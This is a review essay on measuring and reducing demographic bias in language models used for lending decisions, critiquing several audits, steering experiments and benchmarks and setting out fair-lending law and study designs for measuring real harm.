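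Narrowing the racial gap did not necessarily lower Black applicants' rates. Llama 3.1 70B had set their rates about 32 basis points higher than white applicants' rates, and Cook and Kazinnik closed most of that gap by steering the model on the white applicants' files. The white applicants' average rate must therefore have risen by about 22 basis points or more, while the Black applicants' rates stayed the same. The "no bias" instruction lowered rates for both groups.

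The method would also be difficult to use. A lender would have to know each applicant's race to decide whose activations to change, and would then deliberately process the two groups differently. The best strength was also specific to each test. For Mistral, even the sign changed, from −0.04 with the simple prompt to 0.06 with the detailed one.

Cook and Kazinnik probably overstate the improvement, because they chose $\alpha$ using the same 197 profiles on which they measured it. The baseline is also uncertain. One of their tables shows that Llama 3.1 8B quoted the two groups different rates for 43 profiles, and another shows 24 before steering, although they ran the models without randomness. They state that steering did not impair the models' overall performance, but do not report how well the models assessed risk before or after it.

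### Whether instructions only mask bias

Cook and Kazinnik did not test an instruction to be fair. They base their case against instructions on maps of activations, which show that the difference between "Black" and "white" appears in many parts of the model. But any model that reads those words must represent the difference somehow. The maps show that the model represents race, and the rate gaps show that race affects its answers, but neither shows how it would answer if the prompt told it to ignore race.

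In another experiment, they told Mistral that it was a white, Black or Latino loan officer. With the simple prompt, the "white officer" charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants, and the "Black officer" charged them 37 less. With the detailed prompt, the "white officer" charged Black applicants 14 basis points more and the "Black officer" charged them 7 more. These results support part of each side's argument. Changing a single word in the instructions can greatly change the gap, as Bowen and colleagues would expect, but a lender could also change the gap by accident when it edits a prompt for another reason.

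Control vectors have the same limitation that Cook and Kazinnik see in instructions. The weights still contain whatever produced the gap in mortgage decisions, so switching the vector off brings the gap back.

### Equal decisions and a racial signal in Gemma-3

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied models that already treated Black and white applicants equally. They created 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same financial details but different names, one associated with Black Americans and the other with white Americans. Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model trained to follow instructions, had to answer A for approval or B for denial.

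The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white name and 10 the Black name. The model's confidence in its decisions did not differ significantly between the two groups either.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token of each prompt, where the model produces its answer. For $N$ pairs, the mean difference at layer $l$ is

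$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

where $B$ and $W$ mark the application with the Black- and white-associated name. Averaging cancels out differences that are particular to one pair of names and keeps what the pairs have in common. The length of $\mu^l$ grew from nearly zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses just before it answers.

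The growth is less striking relative to the overall size of the activations, which can also increase from layer to layer. The mean difference was about 1% of that size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the signal seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the activations as a whole between those layers.

### The steering test

To find out whether the signal could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations at one layer:

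$$\tilde h^l = h^l + d \cdot \alpha \cdot \mu^l$$

The direction $d$ is +1 to move an application towards the Black average and −1 to move it towards the white average. The strength $\alpha$ was set to zero and to values from 5 to 40. The experiment used 100 pairs, in which Gemma-3 had originally approved 32 applications with white names and 31 with Black names.

Steering the model's activations for the 32 approved white-name applications towards the average for Black-name applications, at layers 18 to 24 and a strength of 40, turned almost all of them into denials. Steering approved Black-name applications towards the white-name average had little effect, and steering in either direction turned few denials into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the hidden bias works in one direction.

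That conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. First, if the effect were symmetrical, moving approved Black-name applications towards the white average would make approval more likely, so they would stay approved, as they did. Second, few denied Black-name applications became approvals when moved towards the white average. This is a more informative test, but those applications may have started much further from the borderline. If positive scores mean approval and steering changes every score by 2 points in the expected direction, an approved application with a score of 1 would become a denial when moved towards the Black average, while a denied one with a score of −5 would remain a denial when moved towards the white average. Comparing changes in scores, instead of counting changed decisions, would avoid this problem.

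Qwen2.5-14B, another open model that made equal decisions, showed the reverse pattern. Steering had the most effect on applications with Black-associated names, and it worked in later layers. This makes it hard to interpret the signal as one prejudice that the models share. Llama 3.1 8B also made equal decisions and showed a growing signal, but steering did not reliably change its answers. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave less than half its probability to the two permitted answers, so the steering had disrupted it.

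Tripathy and Buckmann included a control that many steering studies lack: vectors built from pairs of names associated with the same race. These flipped far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter than the racial vector, and the paper does not report rescaling the vectors to equal length. At equal values of $\alpha$, adding the racial vector therefore made a larger change to the model's activations. The same problem affects a test that added the vector from layer 46 at layer 24. A strength of 10 was enough to flip every approval, but the layer 46 vector was also longer to begin with.

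### Forty times the natural difference

A strength of 1 corresponds to the average difference that changing the name makes to the activations. The 1,500 pairs already test a change of about that size, and the decisions hardly differed. At a strength of 40, the added vector is roughly 40% as large as the activations, a larger change than any ordinary name would produce.

Suppose that steering changes the model's decision score $M$ in a straight line:

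$$M(\alpha) = M(0) + \alpha s$$

If an application starts at $M(0) = 2$ and becomes a denial at $\alpha = 40$, then $s = -2/40 = -0.05$. Replacing a white name with a Black one would lower its score by 0.05. A change that small could alter the decision only for applications already within 0.05 of the borderline. Steering can therefore flip nearly every approval even if the same signal almost never changes a decision in ordinary use.

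The real relationship may not be a straight line, but the experiment still shows that the model's later layers can respond to this direction. Tripathy and Buckmann also report that someone could deliberately undo the equal treatment. Neither result shows that the model treats applicants unequally when a lender uses it normally.

### Why the audits reach different results

The audits differ in several ways at once.

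| | Bowen and colleagues | Cook and Kazinnik | Tripathy and Buckmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | eight, from 2023 and 2024 | five open models, from 2024 | three open models, mainly Gemma-3 |
| Applications | real, with assigned credit scores | simulated from real data | invented |
| Main cue | stated race | stated race | name |
| Decision | approval and rate | mainly rate | approval |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how race was signalled. In the audit by Bowen and colleagues, names produced an approval gap of 1.3 points, only 15% of the gap produced by stating race, with a margin of error of about 1 point. For Gemma-3, the 22 pairs with different decisions imply a gap of 0.1 points, with a margin of about 0.6. A true gap of around half a point would fit both results, so the two audits do not clearly contradict each other about names.

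The type of decision also matters, since several models in the earlier audit had equal approvals but unequal interest rates, and Tripathy and Buckmann did not ask for interest rates. Gemma-3 may be fairer because developers have improved their training since 2024, but this is a guess until the model is given a stated race and asked for an interest rate.

### Removing bias or suppressing it

The dispute is partly about whether suppressing bias counts as success or whether the bias must be removed. Bias is suppressed if the model's decisions are equal even though it still represents race in a form that could affect them, and removed if the model can no longer use race in this way. By this definition, neither an instruction nor a control vector removes bias, and Tripathy and Buckmann argue that instruction training did not remove it from Gemma-3 either.

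For an applicant, only an equal decision matters, whatever happens inside the model. A model is not unfair merely because it represents someone's race. A human loan officer may guess an applicant's race from a name and still apply the same rules to everyone. Similarly, Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames found that newer models associated surnames with social status but hardly used them in their decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that erasing every trace of race could also damage a model's useful abilities.

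The case for removing bias rather than suppressing it is that suppression may fail when something else changes. The strongest evidence for this comes from ordinary changes rather than steering. GPT-4 Turbo's gap grew within three months, and Mistral's changed sign with the loan officer's stated race. A lender that relies on suppression therefore needs to retest after each change to the model or prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend checking activations as well as decisions. This could give early warning of a problem, but only if researchers first show that a larger internal signal predicts larger gaps in decisions. Their study could not test this because all three of its models made equal decisions.

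### Evidence that a remedy lasts

Bowen and colleagues would need to show that the instruction "use no bias" still works on other models, at later dates and with different wording. They could have checked this in their July 2024 run, but the results they report from it cover only the original prompt. They would also need to test the instruction on full applications, including names, addresses and other documents, and compare it with a neutral sentence as a control.

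For control vectors, Cook and Kazinnik would need to choose the direction and strength on one set of applicants, then measure the gap on another set with new prompts. The same intervention should apply to every applicant, so the lender need not know anyone's race. They would also need to show that the model still distinguishes safe from risky borrowers. A direct comparison with the "no bias" instruction on the same five models would test their claim that instructions are not enough.

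Tripathy and Buckmann did not propose a remedy of their own, and their results do not show whether the equal treatment produced by a developer's training lasts. To find out, they would need to repeat the 1,500 pairs with stated race, interest rates and longer applications, and after routine updates to the model. They would also need to separate the effect of instruction training from what the model had learned before. They tried the version of Gemma-3 without that training, but it approved every application regardless of credit risk, so it could not serve as a comparison.

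## Measuring harm once a model is in use

The tests described so far end when a model gives its answer. That answer causes someone to lose money or an opportunity only if it changes a decision and the decision leaves the person worse off. Measuring harm therefore requires following real cases for months or years, and no published study appears to have done this for a language model that a lender uses.

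### From a score to a loss

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read letters in which loan applicants explain missed payments. The model rates each letter from 0 to 100, and the rating becomes part of a larger credit score. A loan officer sees the resulting recommendation and accepts or overrides it. The bank then approves or refuses the loan, and the consequences appear later.

If a bank uses a language model to rate credit applicants' letters, and the model rates women's letters 5 points too low, the effect depends on how the bank uses the rating. If the rating makes up a tenth of the credit score, the bias lowers a woman's score by half a point and changes the recommendation only if she would otherwise have been less than half a point above the cut-off. If the bank rejects every applicant whose letter is rated below 60, the bias disqualifies every woman whose letter deserved between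 60 and 65. A laboratory test can find the 5-point difference, but measuring how many recommendations change also requires the bank's scoring formula and data on its actual applicants.

Laboratory tests usually treat the model's answer as the decision, which leaves out the choice a loan officer makes after seeing it. They also tend to reduce the decision to approval or refusal, though a real lender can also approve a smaller amount, charge more, ask for extra documents or take longer to decide.

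A test of approval rates counts every refusal equally, but the loss to the person refused depends on their other options and whether they could have repaid the loan. Someone refused a three-year loan of \$10,000 at 12% interest might borrow elsewhere at 18% and pay about \$1,060 more. Another person might find no lender and be unable to buy a home. For a third, the refusal could have prevented a debt they could not repay.

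### Repayment is visible only for approved borrowers

A lender cannot easily tell whether the people it refused were good borrowers, because it has no repayment records for them. In this example, 1,000 people apply from each of two equally creditworthy groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 720 (90%) | 540 (67.5%) |
| Would default | 200 | 200 |
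| Approved, of those who would default | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) |
| Repayment rate among approved borrowers | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The lender rejected 260 creditworthy people from group B and 80 from group A, yet borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. It knows that it approved 76% of group A and 57% of group B, but it cannot tell whether group B contained fewer people who would repay.

The lender's records limit how low each group's true positive rate could be. If everyone the lender refused would have defaulted, the rate is 100% in both groups. If they would all have repaid, it is 75% for group A (720 of 960) and 56% for group B (540 of 970). Because these ranges overlap, the lender cannot tell which group it treated worse.

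Lending to some of the refused applicants at random would narrow the range. If the lender approved a random 43 of the 430 people it refused in group B and 26 of them repaid, it could estimate that about 260 of the 430 were creditworthy, give or take about 60. The other 17 would default, which would harm them and lose the lender money. Using credit records from other lenders is cheaper, but these cover only the refused applicants who found a loan elsewhere, often on different terms.

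### Race is often missing from the records

Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to each. US lenders must record race and sex for most mortgage applications, but they generally may not ask about race in applications for other consumer credit. In 2010, Congress ordered lenders to collect data on applications from small businesses owned by women or minorities. Lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply with the latest version of the resulting rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

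Where the data are missing, analysts often infer race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants. Of the people whom the method labels white, 90% are white and the rest are Black. Of those whom it labels Black, 70% are Black and the rest are white. The apparent approval rates are

$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 70 = 79\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.7 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 80 = 73\%$$

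so the 10-point gap looks like 6 points. This calculation assumes that mislabelled people have the same chance of approval as the rest of their group, which may be false. The method is likely to mislabel Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods, and if these applicants have higher incomes, removing them from the group labelled Black makes the gap look larger.

Where the law allows, a lender could ask a random sample of applicants to state their race and use the answers to correct the estimate, much as researchers use a gold sample to correct a classifier's labels. People who decline to answer could still skew the result.

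### Staff may follow the model unevenly

A model that treats groups equally can still lead to unequal decisions. If it recommends refusing 20 of every 100 applicants in each group, and officers overturn ten of those refusals for group A but only five for group B, the approval rates are 90% and 85%. Officers can also correct most of a biased model's mistakes. To separate the model's bias from the officers', a lender has to record the model's recommendation before the officer acts, as well as the final decision.

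Officers may also respond to the reasons a model gives. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested whether five general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explain the same decision differently when the person's name or other demographic details change. Each prompt gave the model a decision to justify, in one of 80 scenarios, 20 of them about credit. Two explanations of the same decision, written for people with different demographic details, differed in length by 30 words on average.

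Veldanda reports highly significant differences on all eight measures, including tone, certainty and reading level. But the test only checked whether the absolute size of each difference was above zero, which would be true of almost any two texts that are not identical. The study has no baseline, such as a comparison between two names associated with the same group. The direction of the differences is more informative, but the evidence for it is weak. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than for men, and explanations for Muslims gave fewer separate reasons than for Christians. Only four of 25 such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

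Veldanda also tried two instructions on the two models with the largest differences. One was to ignore personal characteristics, and the other was to give equally detailed and respectful explanations. Each instruction reduced by 78% to 95% the difference between groups in how much an explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision. Neither had a significant effect on differences in length, tone or certainty. As Veldanda acknowledges, the reduction could mean that the explanations became equally good or equally vague. The study did not show the explanations to loan officers or applicants, so their effect on overrides and appeals is unknown.

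### Models, prompts and applicants change

A test result describes one model with one prompt at one time. One of the mortgage audits found that GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals grew within three months. A lender may not know that its model has changed. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected some data through software that recorded only the model's product tier, not its exact version. They also sent the same request three times to a model on their own computer, with random sampling turned off, and got two different actions.

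Approval rates can also change because the applicants do. In the earlier loan example, the lender approved 95% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, and 60% of group B would repay. If a recession cut that share to 50%, group B's approval rate would fall from 65% to 57.5% without any change in the model. A lender that watched only approval rates might conclude that its model had become more biased.

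Repayment takes time to observe. If a lender waits two years to see who defaults but replaces its model every six months, its results describe a model it no longer uses.

### How many applicants a test needs

Small gaps are hard to detect among real applicants. Suppose the true approval rate is 80% in one group and 78% in the other. A lender wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. With groups of equal size, the number it needs in each is

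$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.1716)}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the required sample size.

| Approval rates | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,100 |
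| 80% and 78% | 6,500 |
| 80% and 79% | 25,600 |

If the group with the lower rate makes up only a tenth of applicants, detecting the 2-point gap requires about 37,000 applications, 3,700 of them from that group. Inferring race also increases the number needed. With the error rates in the example above, a 2-point gap would look like 1.2 points, and the lender would need about 18,000 people per group.

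Laboratory tests need far fewer cases than studies of a model in use because they compare each application with a copy of itself, which removes the differences between applicants. This makes them good at detecting whether a model responds to a name or a label, but does not help them find gaps that arise from real differences in applicants' documents or from what staff do afterwards.

### A regulator's pilot study

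The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), one of the few studies of bias in text models by a financial regulator. It tested six public sets of word embeddings, none of them trained for finance. Three give each word a fixed vector (GloVe, word2vec and spaCy), and three come from language models (BERT, the sentence model SBERT, and GPT-2). The study covered gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background.

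Dwyer and colleagues used hard debiasing, a form of projection that removes the direction only from words that should be neutral and leaves it in the pairs that define it, such as "man" and "woman". They applied it to each of the six characteristics in turn and measured bias in four ways before and after.

The simplest measure used 95 incomplete analogies, such as "man is to mortgage as woman is to ...". Dwyer and colleagues judged whether each answer was a harmful stereotype and whether it made sense. One biased answer from GloVe was "able is to finance as disabled is to welfare".

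| Embeddings | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Incorrect answers before | Incorrect answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| word2vec | 19 | 30 | 22 | 51 |
| spaCy | 24 | 37 | 26 | 53 |
| SBERT | 4 | 29 | 4 | 35 |
| BERT | 16 | 41 | 53 | 87 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 27 | 88 | 90 |

By this measure, debiasing made every set of embeddings more biased and less accurate. Part of the increase in bias comes from the loss of accuracy. After debiasing, spaCy's vectors gave "unemployed" as the answer to ten of the 15 analogies about rich and poor people. These count as ten biased answers but look more like the result of one fault in the vectors.

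WEAT, the association test, gave a more favourable result. Dwyer and colleagues looked for ten stereotypes and found only four in any of the embeddings, including an association between socioeconomic background and education. Debiasing mostly weakened these four, although the link between age and responsibility grew stronger in SBERT and GPT-2. Dwyer and colleagues found no significant link between men and work or women and family, whereas the original WEAT study reported a strong one in the same word2vec embeddings. Whether WEAT detects a stereotype can depend on the word list, since the original study represented the sexes with first names, while Dwyer and colleagues used words such as "he" and "she".

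The third measure is how far each word extends along the direction that debiasing removes. Average scores fell close to zero for most of the embeddings, as they must if the method works as designed, but stayed high for BERT and GPT-2. Except in GPT-2, the direction explained no more than 40% of the variation between the paired words, so it missed much of the relevant information. The fourth measure is how often a classifier can recover each word's original association from the debiased vectors. The classifier was right 92% of the time for gender in GloVe and more than 77% of the time in every other case, which agrees with Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 findings.

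The measures disagree because they respond to different properties of the vectors: the single nearest word, an average over a list, one direction, or any pattern a classifier can find. None of them shows which property is relevant to a bank's customers. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that a bias measure should predict something outside the model. They compared several measures with US employment figures for men and women. Their own measure for word embeddings correlated closely with the figures, while some earlier measures were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with them. By their measure, debiasing methods generally failed to reduce bias and sometimes increased it.

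Employment figures still don't measure harm. For the FCA's purposes, the outcome to predict would be something like whether a bank's chatbot gives different answers to customers who write in different styles. Dwyer and colleagues suggest this kind of test for future research, and note that their study is not guidance to firms.

### Models that make decisions

AgentFairBench tests models in a way that is closer to real use, asking them to decide cases instead of completing analogies. Morla and colleagues gave four general-purpose models invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable. Each profile appeared with six kinds of name, associated with white, Black or Hispanic men or women. In the lending task, the model approved or refused the loan and chose one of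 five interest rate levels.

The benchmark's main contribution is a correction to how researchers separate bias from randomness. A model may score the same profile differently each time, so researchers compare the spread between groups with the spread between repeated runs. An earlier draft by Morla and colleagues compared the highest and lowest of six group scores with the difference between two identical runs. The first spread was 2.4 times the second, and they took this as evidence of substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is wider on average than the range of two. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected ranges are $2.534\sigma$ and $1.128\sigma$, and

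$$\frac{2.534\,\sigma}{1.128\,\sigma} \approx 2.25$$

Nearly all the apparent bias was therefore an artefact. Comparing the spread of six group scores with the spread expected from six repeated runs avoids this error.

After Morla and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, none of the ten lending results showed a consistent difference between names, but four hiring results did. In each of those four, white men's names received the lowest average scores, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

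The lending result is evidence against large effects only. With 12 loan profiles, one changed decision shifts a flip rate by 8 percentage points. With three runs per profile, the test had a 92% chance of detecting a shift 0.8 times the standard deviation of the model's own randomness, but only a 48% chance of detecting one 0.5 times as large as that standard deviation. Morla and colleagues also count Llama's lending results as evidence against large effects, but they ran Llama only twice per profile, which lowers those chances to 77% and 33%. Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loan profiles, leaving few decisions that a name could have changed.

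The models also acted less than the benchmark's title suggests, because they made each decision in response to a single request and ran no tools. This was true even though some prompts asked them to reason first, imagine a debate between two reviewers, or say whether they wanted more information. Morla and colleagues describe the benchmark as a screen to use before release, and warn against treating a pass as legal clearance.

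### Prompts compared with older methods

A lender also has to ask whether it needs a language model for the decision. Banks have long used conventional statistical models, and researchers have developed ways to make these fairer by adjusting the training data, the training procedure or the outputs. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight such methods with eight ways of choosing or altering the 16 solved examples in a language model's prompt. They used data on income, reoffending and credit card default. Their main language model was GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model.

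Across all the tasks, the conventional methods had an average demographic parity difference 48% smaller than that of the prompt-based methods, and were 11% more accurate. The next table shows the results for the data on defaults, which cover 30,000 customers. The gap is the percentage-point difference between groups in how often the model predicted that someone would not default.

| | Accuracy, sex test | Gap by sex | Accuracy, age test | Gap by age |
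|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, no mitigation | 81.3% | 2.1 | 81.3% | 5.3 |
| Conventional models, average of eight methods | 81.0% | 1.2 | 80.8% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no mitigation | 77.9% | 8.7 | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of eight methods | 66.9% | 3.7 | 67.5% | 6.8 |

The prompts more than halved GPT-4o-mini's gap by sex but made its gap by age almost four times as large. They also lowered accuracy to about 67%. About 78% of the customers in this dataset did not default, so predicting that nobody would default would have been more accurate. The conventional methods narrowed both gaps with almost no loss of accuracy.

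Li and colleagues also tested four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only on the income data. The conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Fine-tuning a language model on all the training data worked better than prompting, but was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods. These counts somewhat overstate the certainty of the results, because Li and colleagues used only three random splits of each dataset, so many of the results are based on data from the same people.

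Earlier studies had reported better results for prompts, probably because their test sets had equal numbers of men and women, and of high and low earners within each sex. When Li and colleagues switched from such balanced sets to random samples, the average parity gap rose by 138% and the gap in true positive rates by 50%.

The first increase follows from the earlier formula for the parity difference, $(r_A - r_B)(t - f)$. Balancing the test set makes $r_A$ and $r_B$ equal, which removes any gap due to men's higher incomes. The increase in the true positive gap may be partly noise, because random variation in small groups inflates the absolute size of a gap. A random sample of 512 people from this dataset would include only about 19 women with high incomes, compared with 128 in a balanced sample. A lender should test on the mix of applicants it receives, but it needs many more than 512 of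 them.

All three datasets are tables of numbers and categories, so the comparison does not show which kind of model a bank should use to read letters or bank statements. The data on defaults also have selective outcomes, because they include only people who already had a credit card.

### What the law requires

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice looks neutral but adversely affects people in a protected group, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* (2026). NCLC opposes the recent changes to the law.

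The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any type of credit, and the CFPB implements it through Regulation B. On 22 April 2026 the agency removed the disparate impact test from the regulation and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is uncertain whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

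Other federal agencies have also pulled back from enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing them in August 2026, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. But US law still allows such claims in some areas. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. New Jersey also has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

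Disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims need different evidence. A disparate-treatment claim alleges that race or another protected characteristic influenced the decision. Tests using pairs of applications that differ only in a name or label are directly relevant, provided they use the lender's own model, prompt and documents. A disparate-impact claim normally starts with unequal results among real applicants. The lender can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, and the claimant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. Debiasing research can support that reply, because a method that narrows the gap without losing accuracy is evidence that such an alternative exists.

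Regulation B also entitles people who are refused credit to know the specific main reasons. A fluent explanation from a language model may not meet this requirement if it does not match the actual reasons for the decision.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A tool that scores the tone of company news for traders is not in this category. The developer of a high-risk credit system must manage its risks, examine its data for possible bias, document how it works, make human oversight possible and monitor it after release. Under strict conditions, the developer may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which eases the problem of missing group data.

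Before first using such a system, a bank must assess its effect on fundamental rights. It must also monitor the system's operation and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 86 gives affected people the right to an explanation. Veldanda attributes the duty to explain decisions to Article 13, which actually covers information for the organisations that use a system. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so the evidence it requires is mainly test results, records and monitoring plans, not proof of equal outcomes.

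Under the original text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Veldanda gives. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender needs to check the current amended text before relying on either date.

The UK has no equivalent law on AI, but the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. It comes closer than the other rules described here to requiring evidence of what happened to customers.

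### Designs that could measure harm

The most direct design is a randomised experiment. A lender sends each new application at random to the original model or the debiased one, then compares the gaps between groups in approvals, prices and later repayment under each model. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants alike on average, so a difference in the gaps reflects the choice of model.

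Such an experiment has to be large because it compares two gaps, each between two groups. Suppose the original model approves 80% of group A and 78% of group B, and the debiased one approves 80% of both. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change, the experiment would need about 12,800 applicants from each group for each model, or 51,000 in total. If debiasing only halved the gap, to 1 point, the total would be about 206,000. A large card issuer could get this many applicants, unlike a small mortgage lender.

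The experiment can also measure how staff use the model. The lender would hide the recommendation from officers in a random share of cases and compare their decisions with those in which they saw it. If officers learn from one case how to handle the next, the lender should randomise officers instead of applications, which raises the number needed. With 200 applications per officer and a correlation of 0.01 between decisions by the same officer, the sample must be larger by a factor of

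$$1 + (200 - 1) \times 0.01 \approx 3$$

Assigning people to a model already known to discriminate would be hard to justify. The design suits cases where the lender does not know which model is better, and it needs a rule for stopping early if one group starts to fare badly.

A staged rollout is easier to fit into normal business. The lender first runs the new model on real applications without using its output, which reveals problems with documents and formats but affects no applicants. It then introduces the model branch by branch in random order. Suppose the approval gap falls from 6 points to 3 in the branches that have the model, and from 6 to 5 in those still waiting. The best estimate of the model's effect is a reduction of 2 points, since the gap also fell by 1 point in branches without it. Subtracting the change in the waiting branches accounts for drift in the mix of applicants,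 which a before-and-after comparison would include in the model's effect.

An outcome audit follows the people affected by decisions the lender has already made. It is better to compare repayment among borrowers whom the lender only just approved than to compare each group's average, which is not enough, as the example with identical rates of 94.7% shows. If the borrowers from group B who were only just approved repay more often than those from group A, the lender probably held group B to a stricter standard. To estimate how a refusal affects people, the auditor can compare those just below the cut-off with those just above it, who should be similar in other respects. The auditor then checks both groups' debts, interest costs and missed payments with all lenders a year or two later.

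All three designs depend on records that a lender must start keeping before it introduces the model: the exact model version and prompt, the documents the model received, its output, the officer's action, the final terms and the later outcome. Without the model version and prompt, the lender cannot trace even a well-measured harm to the model that caused it.
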